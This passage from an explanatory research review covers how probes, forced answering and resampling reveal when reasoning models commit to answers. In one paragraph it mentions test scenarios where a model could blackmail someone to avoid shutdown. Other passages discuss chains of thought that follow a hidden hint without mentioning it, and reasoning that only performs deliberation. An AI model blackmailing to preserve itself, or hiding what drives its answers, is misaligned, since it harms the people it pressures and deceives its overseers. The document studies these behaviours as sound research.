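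David therefore measured the AUC separately for each group and got 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. Difficulty explains part of the original score but probably not all of it, although problems within each group still differ in difficulty. This kind of probe predicts whether the model will be right, so even a perfect one would not show that the model already had an answer. A person can look at an integral and know that they will solve it before they have any idea of the result. *When Does a Language Model Commit? (2026)* makes a similar distinction between predicting whether a model will be right and finding when its preference for one answer becomes stable. The yes-or-no and tool-calling probes largely avoid this problem because they predict which answer the model will give, right or wrong.

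An early reading may also be a first guess that the reasoning can still change. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states, to examine some of these runs just before the model gave its recommendation.

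The oracle output "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended with walking and in 5 of 6 that ended with driving. On unrelated text, it output "walk" only 17% of the time. The model may therefore start out leaning towards walking and occasionally correct itself late. The samples are very small, and the oracle was sensitive to wording. When Jo tested it on states that included the recommendation to walk, it identified the recommendation in 11 of 16 runs if the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 if it was open-ended.

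*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models (2026)* also warns against treating a readable answer as settled. In its arithmetic experiments, the answer the model itself favoured changed substantially during the chain of thought and usually became stably correct only near the end.

The probes of Cox and colleagues may also have been detecting first guesses. They predicted the final answer almost perfectly on anachronisms and social norms, so if the model had a first guess on those tasks, its reasoning rarely changed it. The lower scores on logical deduction could mean that the model had no guess on some questions, changed its guess on some as it wrote, or both.

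## Where in the written reasoning the answer becomes fixed

If the answer to a logic puzzle usually can't be read before the reasoning starts, the model must reach it somewhere in the text it writes. To find where, researchers can cut a finished chain of thought short, alter it, or restart generation partway through, then check which answer the model gives. These methods don't require examining hidden states.

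These tests can give different results for the same chain. The table shows invented numbers for one possible chain on the island puzzle and covers only the verdict on Ana. For the third column, we stop the model after each sentence and make it give a verdict immediately. For the last column, we let it continue reasoning from that point many times and count how often it concludes that Ana is a knight. The 0.55, 0.89 and 0.80 come from the earlier example.

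| Step | Sentence just written | Chance of "knight" if forced to answer | Share of restarted runs ending in "knight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing yet) | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 1 | Suppose Ana is a knave. | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Then Ben is a knight. | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 3 | So Ana and Cy are both knaves. | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 4 | But then Cy, a knave, would be telling the truth, which is impossible. | 0.85 | 0.97 |
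| 5 | So Ana is a knight. | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 6 | That makes Ben a knave, and Cy too. | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If we stopped this model after the third sentence and had it answer, it would call Ana a knave nine times out of ten, but 82% of the runs that continue from there end with the answer that she is a knight.

### Forced answering

To force an answer, researchers cut the chain after some sentence, add the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and add the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model then has to fill in the answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence. For a chain of n sentences, the result is an answer trajectory

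A_0, A_1, …, A_n

where A_0 is the answer with no reasoning and A_i is the answer after sentence i. The last switch is the last place where two neighbouring answers differ:

t* = max { i : A_i ≠ A_(i+1) }

If the answer never changes, t* is −1 by convention. In the island example, the trajectory of more probable verdicts is knight, knave, knave, knave, knight, knight, knight. It has two switches, and t* is 3, so the forced answer is stable from sentence 4 onwards.

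Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its forced answer in only 32% of queries and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. None of their four tasks was a logic puzzle, and the results differ greatly between tasks. In the table, "smoothed" means that the researchers counted a new answer only once it had lasted several sentences in a row.

| Task | Queries where the answer changed | Same, smoothed | Tokens after the last switch, smoothed |
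|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 33.0% | 867 |
| Mathematics with a one-token answer | 80.6% | 76.5% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 2.3% | 1.2% | 856 |

The headline figures are close to averages over the smoothed columns, so they depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Tool choices almost never changed, which agrees with the probe results in the previous section, while answers to math problems usually did. The token counts seem to cover only queries where the answer changed. If so, the 856 for tool choice comes from about a dozen queries out of 1,000, yet it counts for a quarter of the overall average.

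An answer that never changes may be a first guess that the reasoning failed to correct. The researchers also used Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, where accuracy was 5.2%. The smoothed answer never changed in 48.9% of those queries, so even if every correct answer were among them, about nine in ten of the unchanged answers would be wrong.

Some of the reasoning clearly matters. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-4B before it had reasoned at all, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on mathematics. A logic puzzle that the model has to work out step by step is probably more like the mathematics, but researchers would need to test puzzles separately to measure the size of the effect.

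Smoothing would cause a particular problem with island puzzles. Datta and colleagues count a change as a transient flip if the answer returns to its earlier value within three sentences, and they attribute most such flips to local instability rather than deliberate revision. In our example, the forced answer goes from knight to knave and back within three sentences, so the change counts as a transient flip, even though those sentences are the argument by contradiction that shows Ana is a knight.

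### The largest jump in confidence

A trajectory of answers doesn't show how confident the model is in each one. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore recorded a probability p_i after each sentence i. They calculated how much each sentence raised it and called the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary:

Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1)

i* = the sentence with the largest Δ_i

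They also sorted the sentences using a threshold halfway between the confidence with no reasoning, p_0, and the confidence with all of it, p_n:

τ = p_0 + ½(p_n − p_0)

Below the threshold, the model counted as having no guess. Above it, the forced answer counted as a final guess if it matched the answer the model eventually gave and as a mid-guess if it didn't.

The researchers describe p_i in two ways, which put the boundary at different sentences in the island example. In an appendix, p_i is the probability of the first token of the model's eventual answer. That probability jumps from 0.10 to 0.85 at sentence 4, so the boundary is where the contradiction appears. In the main text, p_i is the probability of whichever answer is most likely. It rises most at sentence 1, from 0.55 for "knight" to 0.80 for "knave", so the boundary would mark a supposition that the model later rejects.

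The researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), zebra puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

Across 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so most of the confidence arrived in one sentence rather than gradually. This ratio is for one model on one set of mathematics problems. The formula would also give a boundary if confidence rose evenly, because some rise is always the largest.

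The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. Gemma reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. In every chain, confidence then stayed above the halfway threshold until the end. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer but has little or no effect on it.

Much of that later text seems to express doubt. Sentences beginning with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader cannot use them to tell whether the forced answer is still changing.

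A check can be useful even when it leaves the answer unchanged. Someone who adds up a bill twice usually gets the same total, but the second addition could have caught a mistake in the first. The researchers kept only chains in which the reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, so most of these chains end correctly, and even careful checking would rarely change their answers.

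### How the boundary applies to zebra puzzles

The zebra puzzle data included 335 reasoning chains from gpt-oss-20b, 300 from Qwen3-14B and 273 from Gemma. All three models often had a confident wrong answer before reaching their final one. Of the sentences without a final guess, more had a mid-guess than no guess, even when the researchers raised the threshold from 50% to 70% of the way between p_0 and p_n.

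Chains with more mid-guesses were also longer. For gpt-oss-20b, the median length was 1,126 tokens with one mid-guess and 7,034 with four. Harder puzzles probably produce both longer chains and more wrong guesses, so we can't conclude that each abandoned guess added to the length. But the pattern is very different from what we would expect if the model had its answer at the start and spent the rest of the chain justifying it.

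Finding the boundary requires forcing the model to answer once per sentence, so the researchers also trained a small probe to detect the boundary as the model writes. The probe uses the hidden states at the ends of recent sentences to predict whether the model has no guess, a mid-guess or its final guess. They trained it only on MATH-500, then used it on all four task sets, stopping the reasoning when the probe predicted a final guess twice in a row.

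For gpt-oss-20b, stopping early worked worst on the zebra puzzles, where it saved only 6% of the reasoning tokens and reduced accuracy from 97% to 86%. It saved 25% on AIME 2025 and 35% on GPQA-Diamond, with smaller losses in accuracy. The average boundary for this model came no later than 68% of the way through the reasoning on any task set, so a probe that found it reliably would have saved much more than 6%. The probe's training labels also came from forced answers, so any mistake in that method would carry over to the probe.

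A single boundary may not suit zebra puzzles, because a full solution contains many separate values. A model's answer for who lives in the first house could become fixed long before its answer for what the person in the third house drinks. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) uses a more detailed measure for ZebraLogic, splitting each chain into ten segments and having a language model mark which correct values first appear in each. The same approach would suit the island puzzle, where Ana's type becomes fixed before Cy's.

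### Why the two studies report different rates

Datta and colleagues found that most forced answers never change, while Scalena and colleagues found a sharp change partway through. The results differ mainly because Scalena and colleagues removed every chain where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and Datta and colleagues kept those chains.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right at first and keeps those answers, gets 25 wrong at first and corrects them, and keeps a wrong answer on the other 15. The same behavior gives a 25% rate of changed answers if we include every question, and 100% if we keep only those where reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one. Scalena and colleagues would also have dropped our island example, because its forced answer was correct before the first sentence.

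The two studies also mark different points: the last switch in the top answer and the largest jump in confidence. The last switch can come after the largest jump if the top answer flips briefly and then returns, or before it if the eventual answer takes the lead while its probability is still low. Both teams ran gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort on competition mathematics. Datta and colleagues found that the last switch came about three quarters of the way through the reasoning tokens, somewhat later than the 43–68% for the largest jump.

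### Corrupting the text before and after the boundary

If the text after the boundary has no effect, corrupting it should not change the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. They picked a share of the numbers in the text at random, changed each by between 1 and 5, and then forced the model to answer. In one condition, they kept the whole chain and corrupted only the part after the boundary. In the other, they cut the chain at the boundary and corrupted the part before it. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

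| Share of numbers changed | Corrupted before the boundary | Corrupted after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The model could still read the intact earlier derivation when the researchers corrupted the later text. When they corrupted the earlier text, they also removed everything after it, including any passage where the model might have caught the error. The later text also affects the answer, since changing half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers.

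There is a similar test on logic problems in the work of Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. One of their tasks, PrOntoQA, asks for true-or-false conclusions about made-up categories. For example, if Sam is a zumpus, all zumpus are impus and all impus are rompus, then Sam is a rompus. The researchers changed one step of the reasoning, such as replacing "Every wumpus is a zumpus" with "No wumpus is a zumpus", and deleted everything after it. They then measured the margin m, which is the score of the correct answer token minus the highest score of any other token, and calculated the percentage lost:

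loss = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|

A loss of 100 means that the correct answer has no lead left, and a negative loss means that its lead grew. On PrOntoQA, the average loss was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 21 for Llama-3.1-8B and −52 for Gemma-2-9B. All three models got at least 99% of these problems right with the intact reasoning, so we can learn very little from near-perfect accuracy about how much a model relies on the steps.

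The researchers interpret Gemma's result as a sign that the model already had the answer and that the reasoning only interfered. That is possible, but the corruption might also have helped directly. A false step containing "No" could push a model towards "False", which would increase the margin on every question where "False" is correct.

Ye and colleagues also looked for the step where corruption did the most harm, and concluded that it usually comes 70–85% of the way through, with later steps adding little. The logic task fits this pattern poorly. The most harmful position was the last of 16 steps for Llama and DeepSeek, and step 11 for Gemma. Their method can't fully separate a step's importance from its position, because the corrupted step always comes right before the model's answer. The researchers also acknowledge that corrupting a step could do little harm because the steps before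 it were already enough.

### What the model would say if stopped

The main objection to forced answering is that it shows what a model would output if stopped, which may not be an answer it has settled on. After "Suppose Ana is a knave", the most natural way to complete "Therefore, Ana is a" is "knave", since that agrees with the nearest text. The forced answer may just repeat a supposition that the model hasn't finished testing.

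Scalena and colleagues accept part of this objection. They describe the added words as a soft intervention that pushes the model towards an answer when it might have continued deliberating, and they limit their conclusions to the answer it would give if forced. They also note that considering only the top answer hides some changes. For example, if a sentence raises the probability of "knight" from 0.55 to 0.95, the forced answer is "knight" both before and after it.

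Forced answering can also miss an outcome that is already very likely. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors* that a chain may depend on a sentence that appears late but that the model reliably writes. Forced answers will be wrong until that sentence appears, so every earlier sentence will seem to contribute nothing. In the island example, the contradiction in sentence 4 raises the forced probability by 0.75, but the share of restarted runs ending in "knight" rises by only 0.15 because most runs would have found the contradiction anyway.

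Restarting the model avoids this problem because the model finishes its reasoning in its own way. But a right answer after a restart doesn't show that the model had already settled on it, since a competent solver will usually reach the right answer from scratch.

### Restarting from each token

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for single tokens that change a reply's final answer. They took one reply from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and, at each position, listed up to ten tokens that had at least a 5% chance of coming next. For each of these tokens, they had the model write 30 continuations and recorded the final answers.

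Write o_(t,w) for the distribution of final answers when token w appears at position t. The distribution for the position as a whole weights each token by its probability:

o_t = Σ_w p(w | text before t) · o_(t,w)

If o_t changes abruptly, or if swapping one probable token for another gives a very different distribution, the researchers call that a forking token.

One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation from there ended with the answer Mia Sara. If the token had been "Robin", the answers would have been completely different.

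In a physics question, the model's working supported the correct option, 8.9 m/s². For the first digit of its result, however, the model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%. It wrote 9.8, the familiar value for gravity on Earth, and from then on confidently gave the wrong answer. Sometimes the token that changed the answer was less obvious. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

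These forks are strong evidence that the answer was not fixed in advance, at least for a model that samples its tokens. Hidden states can't encode a random draw that hasn't happened yet, so an answer that depends on the draw at token 34 was not fixed before that draw.

A statistical model detected at least one abrupt change in 63% of questions about joining the last letters of names and in 27–43% of questions from the mathematics and question-answering sets. It detected none in the coin-flip questions, where GPT-3.5's confidence in one answer stayed high throughout. The coin-flip task is closest to the chains of liars, because each flip reverses the result just as each accusation does.

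The answer can stay stable throughout one reply even if a different token at some point could have changed it. The researchers also estimated the chance of getting through a whole reply without drawing a token that would greatly change the outcome. For coin flips, this chance averaged only 0.20. Each such token may be unlikely, but the model has many chances to draw one over a whole reply.

The method needs about a million tokens per question, so the study covered only about 30 questions per task. The study also used GPT-3.5, which predates reasoning models. A reasoning model that writes "Mia" may revise that choice a few sentences later, which would make the fork less decisive.

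In the island puzzle, the first choice of what to suppose matters little, because both openings usually lead to the right answer. A later choice, made after the model has established that Ben is lying, is riskier. Ben claimed that Ana and Cy are both knaves, so at least one of them must be a knight. If the model writes "so both" instead of "so at least", it will probably continue with "are knights". Unless it then checks this against Cy's claim that Ana is a knave, it will settle Ana's type correctly but get Cy's wrong because of that one token.

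### Restarting from each sentence

Sampling at every token takes too much computation for long chains, so Bogdan and colleagues sampled at sentences instead. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they ran the model 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it.

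Many of the runs that start before a sentence will produce nearly the same sentence again, and those runs say little about what it contributed. The researchers therefore kept only runs where the replacement T_i had a different meaning from the original S_i. They measured the sentence's importance as the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(answer | T_i differs from S_i) ‖ p(answer | S_i) ]

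D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose that 97% of runs containing the contradiction in sentence 4 end with Ana as a knight, compared with 75% of runs that write something else there. The importance is then

0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.97) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.03) ≈ 0.34

When the researchers forced answers on the same chains, sentences that carried out calculations made the most difference. When they restarted the model, planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more. A calculation may complete the answer, but an earlier plan often makes that calculation almost inevitable. For the island puzzle, this suggests that choosing whom to make an assumption about could matter more than the deductions that follow, though the study tested only mathematics.

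The result also depends on choosing problems that the model sometimes fails. If the model solved the island puzzle in every run, no sentence could change the distribution of answers, so every sentence would have an importance of zero. The written reasoning might still contain all the steps that produce the answer.

If we replace the sentence containing the contradiction, the model may find the same contradiction two sentences later, making the original sentence look unimportant. In a follow-up paper, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until a sentence's content no longer came back anywhere in the chain, and called the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They then measured its importance using only chains where that content never appeared.

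In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had more effect. A statement that sounds like the reason for a choice may therefore contribute little to it.

Macar and colleagues also compared sentences they wrote themselves with sentences of similar meaning that they resampled from the model. The handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, while the resampled ones had much larger and more consistent effects. This is a reason for caution about the corruption tests, since a model would rarely write those randomly altered numbers itself.

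In another experiment, they found an influence that built up gradually. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first i sentences of the chain, and had the model complete the rest 100 times.

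The model chose the hinted answer more often when it was given more of the chain, and the increase was usually spread over many sentences. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in hinted chains, so the hint seems to have worked partly by making the model less likely to reconsider.

This gradual rise is compatible with the sharp jumps that Scalena and colleagues found. Each slightly biased sentence can make the model more likely to end up choosing the wrong option, but a forced answer changes only when the text so far makes that option more likely than the others. In a logic puzzle, a model could likewise become steadily less likely to test the assumption that Ana is a knave, long before it writes its answer.

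## What can be read from the model's internal state while it reasons

A probe can track the answer through a chain of thought without changing the chain, whereas forced answering interrupts it and resampling replaces part of it. Three research teams used probes this way in 2026, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Boppana, Ma and colleagues report in *Reasoning Theater* that reasoning models often have their final answer from the start and then keep writing as if they were still working it out. Xu and colleagues report that the precise answer to a multi-step problem appears only just before the reasoning ends. Han and colleagues argue that a probe that seems to find the answer may only be detecting the next name the model will write.

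### Early answers to easy questions

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions usually take several steps of reasoning.

At each point in a chain of thought, the researchers predicted the final answer with a probe, with forced answering, and with a second language model that read only the text so far. They told this second model not to solve the question itself, and to predict an answer only if the text leaned towards an option.

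The probe was an attention probe. It takes the hidden states of all the tokens so far at one layer, gives each a weight, and classifies the weighted average. If the model worked out its answer 200 tokens earlier, the probe can give a high weight to the tokens where it did so.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the text reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually for all three methods. The researchers summarised this as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text reader improved during the reasoning, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker.

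The researchers call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but its text doesn't show it. For example, on a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option more than 90% probability from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

Another example shows how a confident early reading can mislead. The question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's prediction was at first the answer that fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% during the discussion of the options. The 38th paragraph brought up the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

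According to the study's abstract, backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's output shifts a lot, but the figures show a smaller difference than this suggests. In 215 of 522 chains from DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. These chains had about 2 changes of course per 100 paragraphs, compared with 4.5 in the others.

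The researchers also checked whether the changes of course coincided with shifts in the probe's output, using windows of ten paragraphs. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift, but this was not the case on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the size of the window. A "wait" is therefore some indication of how uncertain the whole chain is, but it doesn't reliably mark where the answer changes.

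If the probe is confident early, the rest of the reasoning may be unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping early can save up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The savings depend on the confidence required to stop. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

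The answer was readable earlier in the reasoning of larger models. The researchers tested four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Average probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55% for the smallest of these (1.5 billion parameters), 73% for the largest (32 billion), and 88% for R1 itself. For the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose mostly in the second half of the reasoning. This may be because a small model has to work out some answers that R1 can recall from memory.

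### Late answers to parity and zebra puzzles

Xu and colleagues used a different kind of probe, called Tele-Lens, which reads one hidden state at a time. For a state H, it calculates

H̃ = GeLU(H A) B

P = softmax(H̃ L)

A compresses the state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple non-linear function, and B expands the result to the state's original length. L contains the weights the model uses to score the next token. The researchers trained A and B to predict the final answer and left L unchanged. They did this for each layer, on 12 tasks with a fixed set of possible answers.

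They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the 12 tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model wrote much shorter and more direct chains, so they treated it as an upper limit on how far ahead a model might plan.

On the parity task, both models wrote out a running count of the digit in question. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 for both models, about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97 for the trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B.

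The models may still have kept an accurate count. In the two sequences that the paper prints, the counted digit makes up 18 of 41 digits in one and 9 of 14 in the other. At these proportions, the next digit is about as likely to reverse the parity as not, so even a perfect running count would be little help in predicting the final answer. But the whole sequence was in the prompt, so the models could have combined their count with the one remaining digit. The probe found no sign that they did. On the task about loops, the answer likewise appeared only after the model had traced a complete path or loop.

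The zebra puzzles were multiple-choice and asked for a single value, such as the drink of the person in the first house. Xu and colleagues plot individual chains of reasoning from the trained model on mathematical and logical problems, and in these the answer emerges towards the end. An experiment on skipping the reasoning gives numbers for a whole set of zebra puzzles.

In this experiment, the researchers let the model write five tokens of reasoning and measured how uncertain the probe was about the answer:

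H̄ = −(Σ p_i log p_i) / log C

Here p_i is the probability of answer i and C is 20, the number of answer tokens across all the tasks. H̄ is 0 when the probe gives one answer all the probability and 1 when all 20 answers are equally likely. An even spread over six options gives 0.60. H̄ is about 0.1 when, for example, one answer has 91% and another has the rest. If H̄ fell below 0.1, the model skipped its reasoning and answered directly.

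Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 12.4% of MMLU questions and 16.2% of questions about everyday knowledge, but on none of the zebra puzzles, even with the limit raised to 0.2. This is consistent with its accuracy on the zebra puzzles, which was 90.2% with reasoning and 50.6% without.

The model trained on the tasks, by contrast, skipped its reasoning on 18.4% of the zebra puzzles at a limit of 0.1, and on 34.6% at 0.2. So an early answer is possible on this kind of puzzle. A couple of clues can sometimes settle a question about one house, and a model with a lot of practice may learn to spot them. The early answers may also have been confident guesses. Averaged over the 12 tasks, skipping at the limit of 0.1 reduced the trained model's accuracy by about half a percentage point.

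Xu and colleagues also found early answers on knowledge questions, but they interpret them as a rough impression rather than the result of planned reasoning, because the early probe picked the right answer less often than the model did when it answered directly. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The probe works from one hidden state compressed to 256 numbers, so it could easily miss information that the model would use if it had to answer.

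Tele-Lens was also trained to predict the words of the reasoning itself. For the trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the actual token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead, and held up better only on tasks like parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern.

### The name about to be written

Suppose we ask the model only who the knight is, and it writes "It could be Ben" before concluding that the knight is Ana. Just before "Ben", the hidden state has to contain what the model needs to write that name, so a probe that detects Ben there may have found the next word rather than a provisional answer. Just before the model writes "Ana" in its conclusion, the next name and the final answer are the same, so a probe could predict the answer well by detecting only the next name.

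Han and colleagues separated these two possibilities by training two probes of the same design on the same hidden states. One predicts the next candidate the model will name, M, and the other predicts the final answer, F. Both probes read the state just before the model first names a wrong candidate, and only in chains where it has not yet named the right one, so M and F are always different.

Guessing does not give the same score on both. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right with probability 1/K. The next name is never the right answer here, so a probe that had learned only to rule out the right answer would score 1/(K − 1). The emission gap takes both baselines into account:

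Δ = [accuracy(M) − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(F) − average of 1/K]

A large positive gap means that the hidden state contains much more information about the next name than about the final answer. The table gives percentages, with the baseline in brackets. The accuracies are medians over three training runs, so the gap can't always be calculated exactly from them.

| Model and task | Next name | Final answer | Emission gap |
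|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, synthetic deduction | 96.6 (23.4) | 22.1 (18.6) | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, synthetic deduction | 86.7 (24.4) | 24.0 (19.2) | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | 70.5 (21.1) | 16.6 (17.3) | 51.1 |

The result on the Logical Deduction puzzles, from the public BIG-Bench collection, is less secure. Only 61 chains named a wrong object before the right one, fewer than the 150 the researchers had required in advance. They therefore used the first wrong name anywhere in the chain instead, even if the right one had already appeared. In the 61 chains that met the original criterion, the gap was only 15.7 points. All three rows leave out chains that ended in a wrong answer, so we can't tell from them what a probe would find when the model is heading for a mistake.

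The researchers then probed for the final answer at different points in Qwen3.5-4B's solutions to the synthetic problems. Halfway through the reasoning, the probe was right 18.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. The next table shows its accuracy around the point where the model first writes the answer in its conclusion.

| Position | Probe accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before the answer | 18.2% |
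| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

Two tokens after writing the answer, the model can still attend to that word but no longer needs to produce it, and the word becomes harder to read from the current hidden state. The peak therefore seems to have more to do with writing the answer than with having reached one.

Han and colleagues also ran their artificial-signal test here, adding the right candidate's hidden-state pattern to the states just before a wrong name. The probe found the answer 97.5% of the time with the pattern at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% when they added nothing. This suggests that any signal of the answer in that form was very weak in the original states.

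### Where the final answer is easier to read

The same researchers also found a case where the result is reversed. They had Qwen3-8B reason about MMLU questions and used an attention probe over all the text so far, like the one Boppana and colleagues used. This time, they looked at every position where the next option letter the model mentioned differed from its final choice.

Both letters were readable, but the final one was much easier to read. The probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 23.0 percentage points on the next letter and 62.8 points on the final one. These gains aren't directly comparable, because the final letter stays the same throughout a chain while the next letter keeps changing. But the gain on the final letter was still considerably larger as a share of the largest gain possible.

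The probe was already 40.2 points above the baseline on the final answer before the model had written any option letter, so an upcoming mention of a letter cannot explain this result. The probe was also reading the model's own choice, not just the right answer. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the right one 11.5%.

To find out why the order reversed, Han and colleagues ran two models on both tasks with the same method. On the synthetic problems, the probes for the next name did not train properly, so they got no usable result. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B gave the same order as Qwen3-8B, at least at one of the two layers they tested. They treat this as exploratory because some of their preliminary checks had failed. But Qwen3.5-4B has the largest emission gap of the models on the synthetic problems, so the choice of model is probably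 not the main reason for the reversal. The task, the type of probe and the positions remain possible explanations.

### Checking the probe

Using a probe at the start of the reasoning, Xu and colleagues could predict how long the trained model's chains on parity would be. This doesn't show that the model planned the length, because the length of these chains follows the number of digits in the prompt. On the loop task, where prompt length is only weakly related to path length, the prediction was poor.

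Hewitt and Liang proposed a general check in 2019 called the control task, which Han and colleagues cite. It trains the same probe on arbitrary labels that the probe could learn only by memorising them. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its success on the real labels is stronger evidence of the probe's own ability to learn than of what the model's internal state contains.

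Boppana and colleagues ran a related check. Their attention probe got 88.0% right on MMLU-Redux with real labels and 28.2% with random ones, which is about chance. This check guards against some errors in the procedure, but it can't show how much of the answer the probe works out itself. Random labels on one set of questions contain no information about another set, so even a very powerful probe would score at chance on new questions. The result therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the probe only reads the answer from the model.

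It also helps to compare a probe with a classifier that sees only the text. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B read a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, hardly better than the text-only classifier's 0.631. Without that comparison, 0.664 might have looked like a sign that the model was already leaning towards a decision. The probe's AUC stayed close to that level for most of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

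Mendi and Bent also warn that by the end of the reasoning, the hidden states contain information about everything the model has just written, so a probe at that point may be reading back the model's own explanation. By contrast, in a version of the model that they had trained to decide at once, a probe could read the decision at the end of the prompt with an AUC of 0.997. The same kind of probe can therefore find an early decision in this task when there is one.

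Failed probes need to be interpreted as carefully as successful ones. Boppana and colleagues' linear probe on single hidden states was only 31.9% accurate, and they infer that the model doesn't keep its answer at every token. But they trained it with the settings they had chosen for their attention probe. The attention probe's accuracy fell from 88% to about 25% when they made its learning rate a hundred times smaller, so the linear probe may have failed partly because it wasn't tuned. Xu and colleagues did find early answers to MMLU questions in single states, although they used a different model and a non-linear probe.

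### How much of the disagreement is real

Boppana's and Xu's findings conflict much less when we compare similar tasks. Both could read answers early on questions that mainly test recall, and later or more gradually on problems that take several steps. They differ more on how common the early answers are. The probe was at least 90% confident throughout the reasoning in 41% of DeepSeek-R1's chains on MMLU-Redux. Roughly similar confidence at the start let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning on only 12.4% of MMLU questions. The difference could arise because DeepSeek-R1 is about 20 times larger, or because an attention probe can use the hidden states of the whole question.

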